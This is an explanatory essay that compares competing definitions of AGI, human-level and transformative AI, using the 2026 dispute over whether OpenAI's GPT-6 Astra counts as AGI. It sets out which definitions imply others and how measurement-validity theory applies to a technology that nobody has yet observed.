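# Defining human-level and transformative AI: how to test competing definitions and predict where they will disagree

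## Why one AI system can be human-level under one definition and not under another

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that can handle the broad range of mental work people do, unlike a chess program, which handles one kind. Neither AGI nor its related terms have a single agreed definition. "Human-level AI" takes people as the standard, while "transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society or the economy, usually in comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters predict when such AI will arrive, OpenAI and Microsoft once wrote AGI into a contract, and lawmakers who regulate advanced AI have to specify which systems their rules cover. In each case, someone must decide whether a given system counts, and the same system can count under one definition but not another.

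On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Asked whether it marked the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI made no official claim. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

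Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reported. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman had been even less precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This implies that people hold different thresholds, and Brockman did not pick one.

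### What the published tests showed about Astra

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, tried to supply the missing tests. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026), the society noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, while warning that none of them is generally accepted.

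Two of the oldest proposals are Alan Turing's Imitation Game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a human, and the Lovelace Test, which tests whether it can originate something that its designers cannot explain by its design. The society's entry for both is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the support comes from earlier GPT models and did not require running Astra. The evidence for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, is direct. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested Astra and got 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. It had cautioned beforehand that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

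The society also included a list of ten very different tasks that Marcus drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus counted one or two for Astra. Other proposals the society listed involve driving, robotics or holding down a job. One would have the machine make coffee in a stranger's home, an idea that Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* links to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. As the society acknowledged, Astra had not been directly evaluated on some proposed dimensions of intelligence, so its results for those should be left blank rather than marked as failures.

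OpenAI's own figures, which the society collected, are uneven. The test descriptions below draw on Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
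| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Administer systems and write software from a command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Carry a multi-step business workflow across several applications | 41.4% |

These percentages are not on a common scale, and none of them alone shows how a system compares with a human worker. A score of 41% could be superhuman on a test that most office staff fail. Still, someone who defined AGI by research mathematics would now be close to declaring it met, unlike someone who defined it by dependable office automation.

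A verdict needs to name the system being judged as well as the definition. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped formalise and verify it. The AGI Society pointed out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

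### What outside researchers disagreed about

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI has described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools.

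Testing could prove Walsh wrong, because he has a standard in mind and expects Astra to fail it. No test result could answer Johnson's objection until somebody sets the standard. Taken strictly, her argument supports withholding a verdict on Astra more than it supports her stated view that Astra is not AGI.

Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates it to the first large language models, which learned by predicting the next word of a text and could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, still doesn't call today's systems AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computation. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could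 do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Musser attributes much of this disagreement to the fact that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The early language models were general but barely articulate, so they meet a definition that requires only breadth and fail one that also requires expert performance. The consultancy Forrester favored breadth in September, though the title of its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also refers to the low level of ability. Other definitions add further dimensions, such as autonomy, economic value, learning efficiency or a working body. The choice of definition matters a great deal because present systems are stronger on some of these dimensions than on others. It would hardly matter for a system that was equally strong on all of them.

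### Six terms for judging a definition

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, and their vocabulary clarifies much of the September argument. They call such a thing a *construct*. General intelligence is a construct, and so is driving skill. A driving examiner sees turns, stops and glances in the mirror, and infers the skill from them.

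An *operational definition* states which observations would count as the construct being present, just as a driving test lists the manoeuvres a candidate must complete. Brockman illustrated the idea in his Stratechery interview when he said that Turing found "intelligent" too ill-defined to work with and replaced it with a test of whether a human can tell the machine from another human. Brockman did not offer a similar test for Astra.

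*Validity* is how far evidence and theory support the conclusion drawn from a measure. Passing a driving test on empty suburban streets, for example, is weak evidence that someone can handle a motorway in the rain. Because validity belongs to the conclusion, the same score can support a modest claim but not a grand one. Walsh accepts that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, but denies that it measures the rest of human intelligence. Marcus made a broader version of this complaint earlier in 2026 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he argued that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

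*Reliability* is whether repeated measurements or different judges give the same result, as when two examiners in the same car both pass the same driver. OpenAI's published figures for Astra were not entirely reliable. According to Live Science, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, noticed that the company had changed Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. They suspected that OpenAI had rerun its tests under slightly different conditions to get the best score.

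A measure can be reliable without supporting the conclusion people want to draw from it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. Spectators could all have agreed that Hans answered correctly, but his correct answers did not show that he could do arithmetic.

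The last two terms apply once a definition is in use. *Resolution* is the official decision on how a forecasting question turned out. A *threshold* is the point at which a contract or law attaches consequences to a system or its developer, much as the legal alcohol limit does for drivers.

A company's internal policy can also set a line like this, and Astra crossed one. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity when it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI placed Astra at that level and restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The word AGI had no comparable effect. Brockman told reporters that it was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

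### Two definitions, or two judges

One kind of disagreement over whether a system is AGI is a *split verdict*, in which two definitions, each correctly applied, classify the same system differently. In March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. His working definition, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. The same technology would not qualify under a definition that required building a company like Nvidia, since Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 such agents doing that at zero.

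In a *resolution dispute*, people apply the same definition but disagree about whether a system meets it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Suppose two judges use this definition and have the same test results for Astra. One takes "most" to refer to the tasks people do at a computer and concludes that Astra nearly meets the definition. The other weighs work by the wages paid for it, includes nurses and electricians, and concludes that Astra is far from meeting it. Johnson's criticism of the charter predicts such disagreements, because what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, institutions and what a society chooses to reward.

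Split verdicts and resolution disputes need different remedies. More testing cannot settle a split verdict, because both sides may already accept every result. They have to choose a definition and say what they want it for. Better evidence, tighter wording or an appointed referee may settle a resolution dispute. Writing down what a term means can also turn a resolution dispute into a split verdict. For example, once the two judges of the charter each write down what "most" means, they are using two different operational definitions.

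How close a system is to the threshold also matters. Marcus's count of "one or two" tasks out of ten leaves one task in doubt, but the system falls short either way because eight are required. If the count were seven or eight, the same doubt would decide the outcome. An ambiguity in a definition can therefore go unnoticed for years and cause a dispute only when a system nears the threshold.

Forrester accused Marcus of changing definitions in mid-argument. Marcus had helped develop one published definition of AGI and then judged Astra by the ten tasks, several of which seem to Forrester more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus could answer that the tasks were public before Astra appeared. Astra may meet one of his standards and not the other, which would look inconsistent to a reader who treats the two as one.

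### What forecasters, contracting parties and legislators each need

A forecaster needs a question that somebody can decide from evidence available on the closing date. The Marcus–Brundage list, with its ten tasks and pass mark of eight, partly meets this requirement. "Generally smarter than humans" does not, and a forecaster would have to answer Johnson's questions about it before opening the question. A benchmark score provides a numerical threshold, but the question must also name the test conditions, because Astra scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 under some conditions and below 90% under others.

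Parties to a contract need a trigger, an event that both will recognise when money depends on it. A precise test can be a poor choice because each side has reason to dispute the result, and the side that runs the system may be able to tune it to the test. Marcus's question about Huang's incentives would apply more strongly to a company that could change what it owed by making a declaration.

Legislators need to define which systems and developers a rule covers. That definition should follow the harm they are worried about, and generality may not matter, since a narrow system that can break into hospitals is dangerous even if it can do little else. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) describes official review powers at Astra's launch that do not depend on whether a model is called AGI. The European Commission may evaluate a model if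 its documentation is insufficient or if a scientific panel raises an alert. In the United States, where developers submit models for review voluntarily, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which ones count as covered frontier models. An agency can use a secret test, but a forecaster cannot, because nobody outside the government could check the answer.

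## The definitions in use and what each one counts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups definitions of AGI by what they count as the achievement. Some count the tasks a system performs or the paid labour it replaces. Others measure how closely its abilities match a person's, or how efficiently it learns. Definitions of transformative AI count a change in society, and some forecasters focus on the automation of AI research.

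Knowing what type of achievement a definition counts is rarely enough to judge whether a system meets it. Johnson's questions about Astra (which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools) apply to most definitions. A judge may also need to know whether physical work counts, how much the system may cost, how reliable it must be, whether several machines may share the work, and whether anyone has to be using them.

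### Performing cognitive tasks

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system on depth, which is how well it performs compared with people, and breadth, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A general system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is an "Emerging AGI" if it is at least equal to an unskilled human, a "Competent AGI" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert AGI" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso AGI" at the 99th. The top level, artificial superintelligence, outperforms everyone.

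Each rating sets the minimum performance a system must reach on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and competing models as Emerging, although these models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. The researchers consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions.

Competent is more demanding than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with the task and includes only adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. A Competent AGI would come close to being a median translator, a median tax lawyer and a median physicist all at once, which no person is.

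*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, would instead compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. It would make this comparison separately for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and social cognition. A system could beat the median member of that sample at reasoning about contracts and still be worse than the median lawyer. "Above the median human" therefore means different things in the two papers, even though they share several authors.

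Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. They write "most" in the main text, but in a footnote they expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticised the framework for treating generality as either narrow or general, and they propose five levels instead. The criticism seems fair. With only two categories, whether a system that masters 60% of cognitive tasks gets the same label as one that masters 95% depends on a cut-off that nobody has set.

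The framework is clearer about deployment. Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. But what a system can do depends on who operates it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and they accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that effect can be.

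### Doing paid work

In its charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is ambiguous, and the charter does not mention physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also think that a definition based on economic value implies deployment, because an unused system produces no value. But the wording doesn't require deployment, since a system could outperform accountants in a trial without being deployed. The charter also sets no limit on cost, so a system could qualify even if it cost a hundred times the salary of the workers it outperformed. Sam Altman restated the company's AGI mission in *Our principles* (2026) but did not define the term.

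*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives two stricter definitions used by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without help, can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The bar for full automation of labour (FAOL) is that "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation better and at lower cost than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

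Both definitions include physical work. Before asking about FAOL, the survey asked when machines could replace truck drivers and surgeons. The plural "machines" means that a different machine could do each task, so neither definition requires any single system to be general. The FAOL wording is looser still, since it requires only that the machines *could be built*. However, "every" is a strict condition, so HLMI has not arrived if people remain cheaper than machines at folding even one kind of garment.

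*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an earlier survey, defines HLMI in the same sentence, but the abbreviation has had at least two other meanings. In Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, HLMI was a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most" and said whether they meant most professions or the professions most working people have.

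*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines HLMI in more detail. It uses "human-level" in place of "high-level" and requires machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The relevant tasks are those in O\*NET, a database of occupations. This definition has no cost condition, so machines that did every task extremely well but at twice the price of a worker would satisfy it and fail the AI Impacts definition. Readers of a headline about "HLMI" would not know which definition the forecasters were using.

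METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, adds the length of the work as a criterion. It has used "AGI" to mean AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" to an expert standard, including complex projects that last months. A system that answers expert questions well but loses track of a project after a week would not qualify. However, "automates" could mean either that the AI is able to do the work or that it already does the work in workplaces.

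### Beating professionals in every non-physical occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most fully specified definition in this group. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

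These numbers specify most of what the OpenAI charter leaves open, but some of the resulting boundaries are odd. The system need not be able to do a nurse's record-keeping, which is non-physical work, because nursing is mainly physical. A system that costs three times as much as a worker can qualify under this definition, while HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than workers.

The institute asked its panel of experts and experienced forecasters whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when a system would meet these criteria. The panel could agree well after a system meets them, because nobody is likely to test it against professionals in every occupation. It could also agree before any system does, if members vote on a general impression.

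The institute's own summary leaves some room for confusion. A footnote says the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the main definition's 90th percentile, and the footnote omits the cost limit. A system that is better than 95% of accountants but worse than the best ones would meet the main definition but not the footnote's.

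### Having human abilities, or learning efficiently

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of how human mental abilities are organised, and uses a ten-part test battery to score an AI on them. Because the definition counts only abilities, an AI could meet it without taking over any human jobs.

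That makes the standard lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's in one respect, because well-educated adults cannot practise law or design bridges without further training. It may be higher in another, because an employer might not care about a gap that shows up on a test of abilities. For example, a system with a poor long-term memory could still do a bookkeeper's work by looking everything up.

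In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" rather than its performance on them. The definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalise from that experience. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

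Chollet argues that, with unlimited training data, a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalises. His definition therefore takes into account the system's training history, which the other definitions do not use. It gives a scale but no pass mark, though Chollet says that general AI should be compared with humans. To judge whether a language model qualifies, someone would have to decide how much of its training counts as experience and how large a gap in efficiency to tolerate.

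### Changing society

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. His rough definition requires AI to bring about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed one, which a system can satisfy by any of three routes:

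- It can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, and that technology eventually becomes known as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, unaided and at roughly human cost.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon.

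The second route depends only on ability, while the third requires an actual transition. The first combines the two, because a judge would have to wait and see what the new technology did. Karnofsky wanted a term that could cover narrow systems with enormous effects, so neither definition requires human-level ability in all areas.

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people misunderstand it, thinking of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the original industrial revolution changed them far more than the world wars or the later "industrial revolutions" did. He also explains that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact by its forecast date, only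 that the impact might be more or less "locked in" by then. Someone judging the forecast on that date would therefore have to predict whether the full impact would follow.

Some versions replace the historical comparison with a growth rate. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth, assuming that people use the software wherever it is profitable. A simpler version, put to forecasters, requires inflation-adjusted world output in some year to exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from a slump. But a boom from cheap fusion power would count even if AI had nothing to do with it.

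Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer a graded definition. Every grade requires the potential for "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the necessary will, knowledge and resources.

| Grade | Size of the potential change | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
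| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Radical change in measures of human progress and well-being | Agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's rough definition corresponds to the bottom row. An AI technology with effects on the scale of electricity would be "transformative" for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone but not for Karnofsky. They also grade AI by its potential, whereas his definition requires AI that actually brings the transition about.

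### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much narrower milestone called the automated coder. This is an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company while using a fixed share of the company's computing power. Forecasters care about this milestone because faster coding could speed up AI research, which would bring systems that meet the other definitions sooner.

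Coding is only part of research. An automated coder might implement any experiment within an hour but be unable to judge which experiments are worth running. AI Impacts asked about a broader range of skills when it included "AI researcher" among the occupations that machines might fully automate.

### The parameters side by side

None of these definitions sets a permitted error rate. Morris and colleagues come closest when they say that a model "not reliably correct" at code or mathematics does not yet perform well enough. A system that outperforms a professional on average could still invent a figure in one set of accounts out of fifty, and most of the definitions leave unclear whether that matters. The definitions differ widely on the other parameters.

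| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Physical work | Cost limit | One system or many | Must it be in use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent AGI | Median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Not required | None | One | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | "Human workers" | Every task | Included | Cheaper than workers | Many allowed | No |
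| FAOL | "Human workers" | Every occupation | Included | Cheaper than workers | Many allowed | No, and it need not exist yet |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times human labour | One | It must be on sale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Tests of mental abilities | Not the focus | None | One | No |
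| Chollet | People with similar prior knowledge | Unfamiliar tasks within a chosen scope | Depends on the scope | None | One | No |
| Karnofsky, rough definition | None | None | Either | None | Many allowed | In practice, yes |
| Karnofsky, jobs route | Workers | Most 2016 jobs, or half of wages | Included where those jobs need it | Roughly human cost | Many allowed | No |
| Cotra's tenfold growth | None | None | Either | Profitable to use | Many allowed | No, use is assumed |
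| 15% growth in output | None | None | Either | None | Many allowed | In practice, yes |
| Graded scheme | None | None | Either | None | Many allowed | No |
| Automated coder | An AI company's coding staff | Coding | Excluded | Share of computing power | Many allowed | No |

### Which definitions imply others

One definition implies another if anything that satisfies the first must also satisfy the second. Two definitions are independent if either can be satisfied without the other. This matters for forecasting because if A implies B, the probability of A by a given year cannot be higher than the probability of B.

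| If this holds | Must this hold too? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuoso AGI | Competent AGI: yes | The same tasks, with a higher percentile |
| HLMI | FAOL: yes, if an occupation is a bundle of tasks | Coordinating the tasks would have to count as a task as well |
| FAOL | HLMI: no | A machine can be better at a job overall and worse at one part of it |
| HLMI | Karnofsky's jobs route: yes | "Every task" includes the tasks of most jobs |
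| HLMI | Competent AGI: no | Thousands of specialised machines could share the work |
| FAOL | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI: no | The machines may be many, unbuilt or not for sale |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | FAOL: no | Physical occupations could remain human |
| Karnofsky's rough definition | His detailed definition: no, and not the reverse either | Ability does not guarantee a transition, and a transition could come by another route |
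| Radically transformative | Transformative: yes | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build the lower grade into the higher one |
| Transformative | Narrowly transformative: no | The narrow grade requires change focused on one domain |

Neither full automation of labour nor the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI implies the other, although full automation sounds like the most extreme condition on the list. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is independent of all the performance definitions, because a highly trained system can be skilled but learn inefficiently, and an efficient learner may have few skills if it has had little training. The 15% growth rule is independent of every definition based on ability.

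Whether HLMI implies FAOL is more contentious. Grace and colleagues say HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, though they call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. The researchers they surveyed nevertheless expected FAOL decades after HLMI, and those two forecasts cannot both be right if HLMI implies FAOL.

Many links between definitions are predictions, though people treat them as logical. Karnofsky says that anything meeting his detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one. That is a claim about how economies respond to capable machines, and a law or a strike could make it false.

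### A system that can do all remote work but that nobody may use

Suppose a company builds a single system that can do any job a person can do through a computer. Tests show that it outperforms 95% of professionals in each occupation at half their cost, and that it learns new tasks easily. The government then forbids anyone to use it outside those tests.

The system is an Expert AGI in the DeepMind scheme, which requires ability alone and does not require physical work. It is also an automated coder if it runs on the permitted share of computing power. It fails the Forecasting Research Institute's definition only because nobody can buy it. It fails HLMI and FAOL because it cannot wire a house or remove an appendix. The ban is irrelevant to those two definitions because the survey's instructions are to ignore adoption.

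The answer under OpenAI's charter is unclear. Judges could disagree about physical work, as they could with Astra. Because of the ban, they could also disagree about whether a system can "outperform" people at work it is not allowed to do. METR's word "automates" could lead to a similar dispute.

The description leaves out facts needed to apply two of the definitions. Chollet would need to know how much prior knowledge and practice went into the system's skills. Hendrycks and colleagues would need to run their tests on the system. It would probably pass, although professional success does not guarantee every ability on their list.

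The definitions of transformative AI disagree about whether the banned system counts. The system has not precipitated anything, so it fails Karnofsky's rough definition, and world output has not jumped. It could still meet his detailed definition if remote tasks made up more than half of the world's wages. Cotra's definition assumes profitable use, so a judge would ignore the ban and estimate how fast the economy would grow without it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme depends on potential, and the system probably has enough to count as transformative, unless one thinks a permanently banned technology has none.

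If the government lifted the ban and the company put the system on sale, the system would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's technical criteria that day, though the panel would still have to agree. The growth definitions might not be met for years, if ever. HLMI and FAOL would not be met until machines could also do the physical work. If instead the company added capable, cheap robots while the ban stayed in place, HLMI and FAOL could both be met in the laboratory while every worker in the country was still employed.

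## What validity means when no instance has been observed

Nobody has built the banned remote-work system, yet most of the definitions classify it. The value of those classifications depends on whether the definitions are valid, which researchers usually investigate by looking at cases. A psychologist with a new anxiety test, for example, gives it to anxious people and calm people and compares their scores. Nobody can do this with a test for AGI, because there is no system that everyone accepts as AGI. A disputed case cannot show whether a test works, so the claim by Huang and a few others that AGI exists does not solve the problem.

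How much the lack of an observed instance matters depends on what validity means, and scholars disagree about that. Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2001), counted thirty-seven adjectives that researchers had attached to the word. Many of these are competing labels for the same thing, but some accounts of validity lead to different conclusions about a technology that does not exist yet.

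### Five accounts of validity

The physicist Percy Bridgman held in the 1920s that a concept is just the procedure for measuring it. Length measured with a rod and length measured with light are then two concepts, even if the numbers always agree. Under this view, called operationalism, people can define AGI before any system qualifies, because they can write the test first. But a test of AGI could then never be wrong about AGI, because the test would define the concept. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two set-ups, so a strict operationalist would say they measure different things. Some definitions would not yet express a concept, because nobody has a procedure for establishing that machines "could be built" to do any occupation.

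Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain why most psychologists want more than this. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the time since it last ate. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its lawlike relations to other things, which they called a nomological network. Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition, its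 scores should have correlated with class and career aims, so anxiety is now the better explanation.

Researchers could draw up a network like this for AGI in advance. They might predict that a generally intelligent system would learn an unfamiliar job from a few days' instruction and would cope when its tools changed. But these predictions would be guesses, so if a system passed the test and did not behave as predicted, the fault could lie with the test or with the theory. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) associates this difficulty with weak theories in general.

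The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity concerns how people interpret and use a score, including the consequences of using it. Some consequences of a definition occur long before any system meets it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that leaving physical tasks out of a definition can influence which kinds of AI people develop. Others follow only when somebody applies the definition to a real system and acts on the result, and nobody can observe those consequences yet.

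Michael Kane, another test theorist, treats validity as an argument and expects the tester to state every inference in it. Suppose a system scores 90% on a set of office tasks and its developer says it can replace office staff. The developer is assuming that the system would do as well on other tasks of the same kind, that it would do as well in a working office, and that this would be good enough to replace people. More tests could support the first inference, and a trial in real offices could support the second. The third depends partly on what an employer will tolerate. Kane's account is the easiest to apply before a technology exists, since people can write out the argument and say what evidence each step needs, though they still have to collect that evidence.

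Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler view in *The Concept of Validity*, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. McCullough (2017) concludes from this, in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, that nothing can measure a trait that does not exist.

The attribute that a test for AGI measures is better defined as general ability, which people have and present systems may have to some degree. AGI is then a high level of that ability. If the attribute were AGI itself, every test for it would be invalid until the first AGI existed, and some would then become valid even though the tests had not changed, which seems wrong. With general ability as the attribute, researchers can check the causal condition. For example, if a model scores well because the answers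 were in its training data, its ability did not cause the score.

### From a background concept to a score

Adcock and Collier divide measurement into four levels, which help show what a critic of a definition is objecting to. The *background concept* is everything people associate with a term, and the *systematised concept* is the explicit definition a researcher adopts. *Indicators* are the procedures for scoring cases, and *scores* are the results.

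Suppose an index of democracy gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for the years before 2000, when the dominant party lost the presidency. One critic may say the index does not capture its author's definition of democracy. Another may say the definition leaves out something essential. Adcock and Collier treat only the first complaint as a question about the validity of the measurement, and the second as a dispute about the concept.

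Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a version of this scheme to AI. They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to a test. For example, people use the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath to evaluate mathematical reasoning, but MATH's developers started from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's had AI's potential contributions to mathematical research in mind. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition or none at all.

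Unlike Adcock and Collier, Wallach and colleagues also apply the term "validity" to disputes about concepts. For them, whether a definition captures the main parts of the background concept would be a question of validity. On Adcock and Collier's stricter view, much of the September argument about Astra was not about validity. The broader usage is more helpful for AGI, provided that critics say which step they are criticising.

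The background concept of human-level AI is broad enough to include holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and replacing accountants. People disagree little at this level because nobody has excluded anything yet. Definitions start to differ when someone has to choose which of these abilities to require.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe two proposals with fairly concrete procedures. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can perform acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which a system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The table compares these with definitions from the previous section.

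| Definition | Systematised concept | Procedure for scoring a system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | None |
| Employment test | Machines do the jobs that people ordinarily do | Fraction of jobs acceptably performed |
| Modern Turing Test | A system is capable enough to succeed in business | Turn $100,000 into $1 million |
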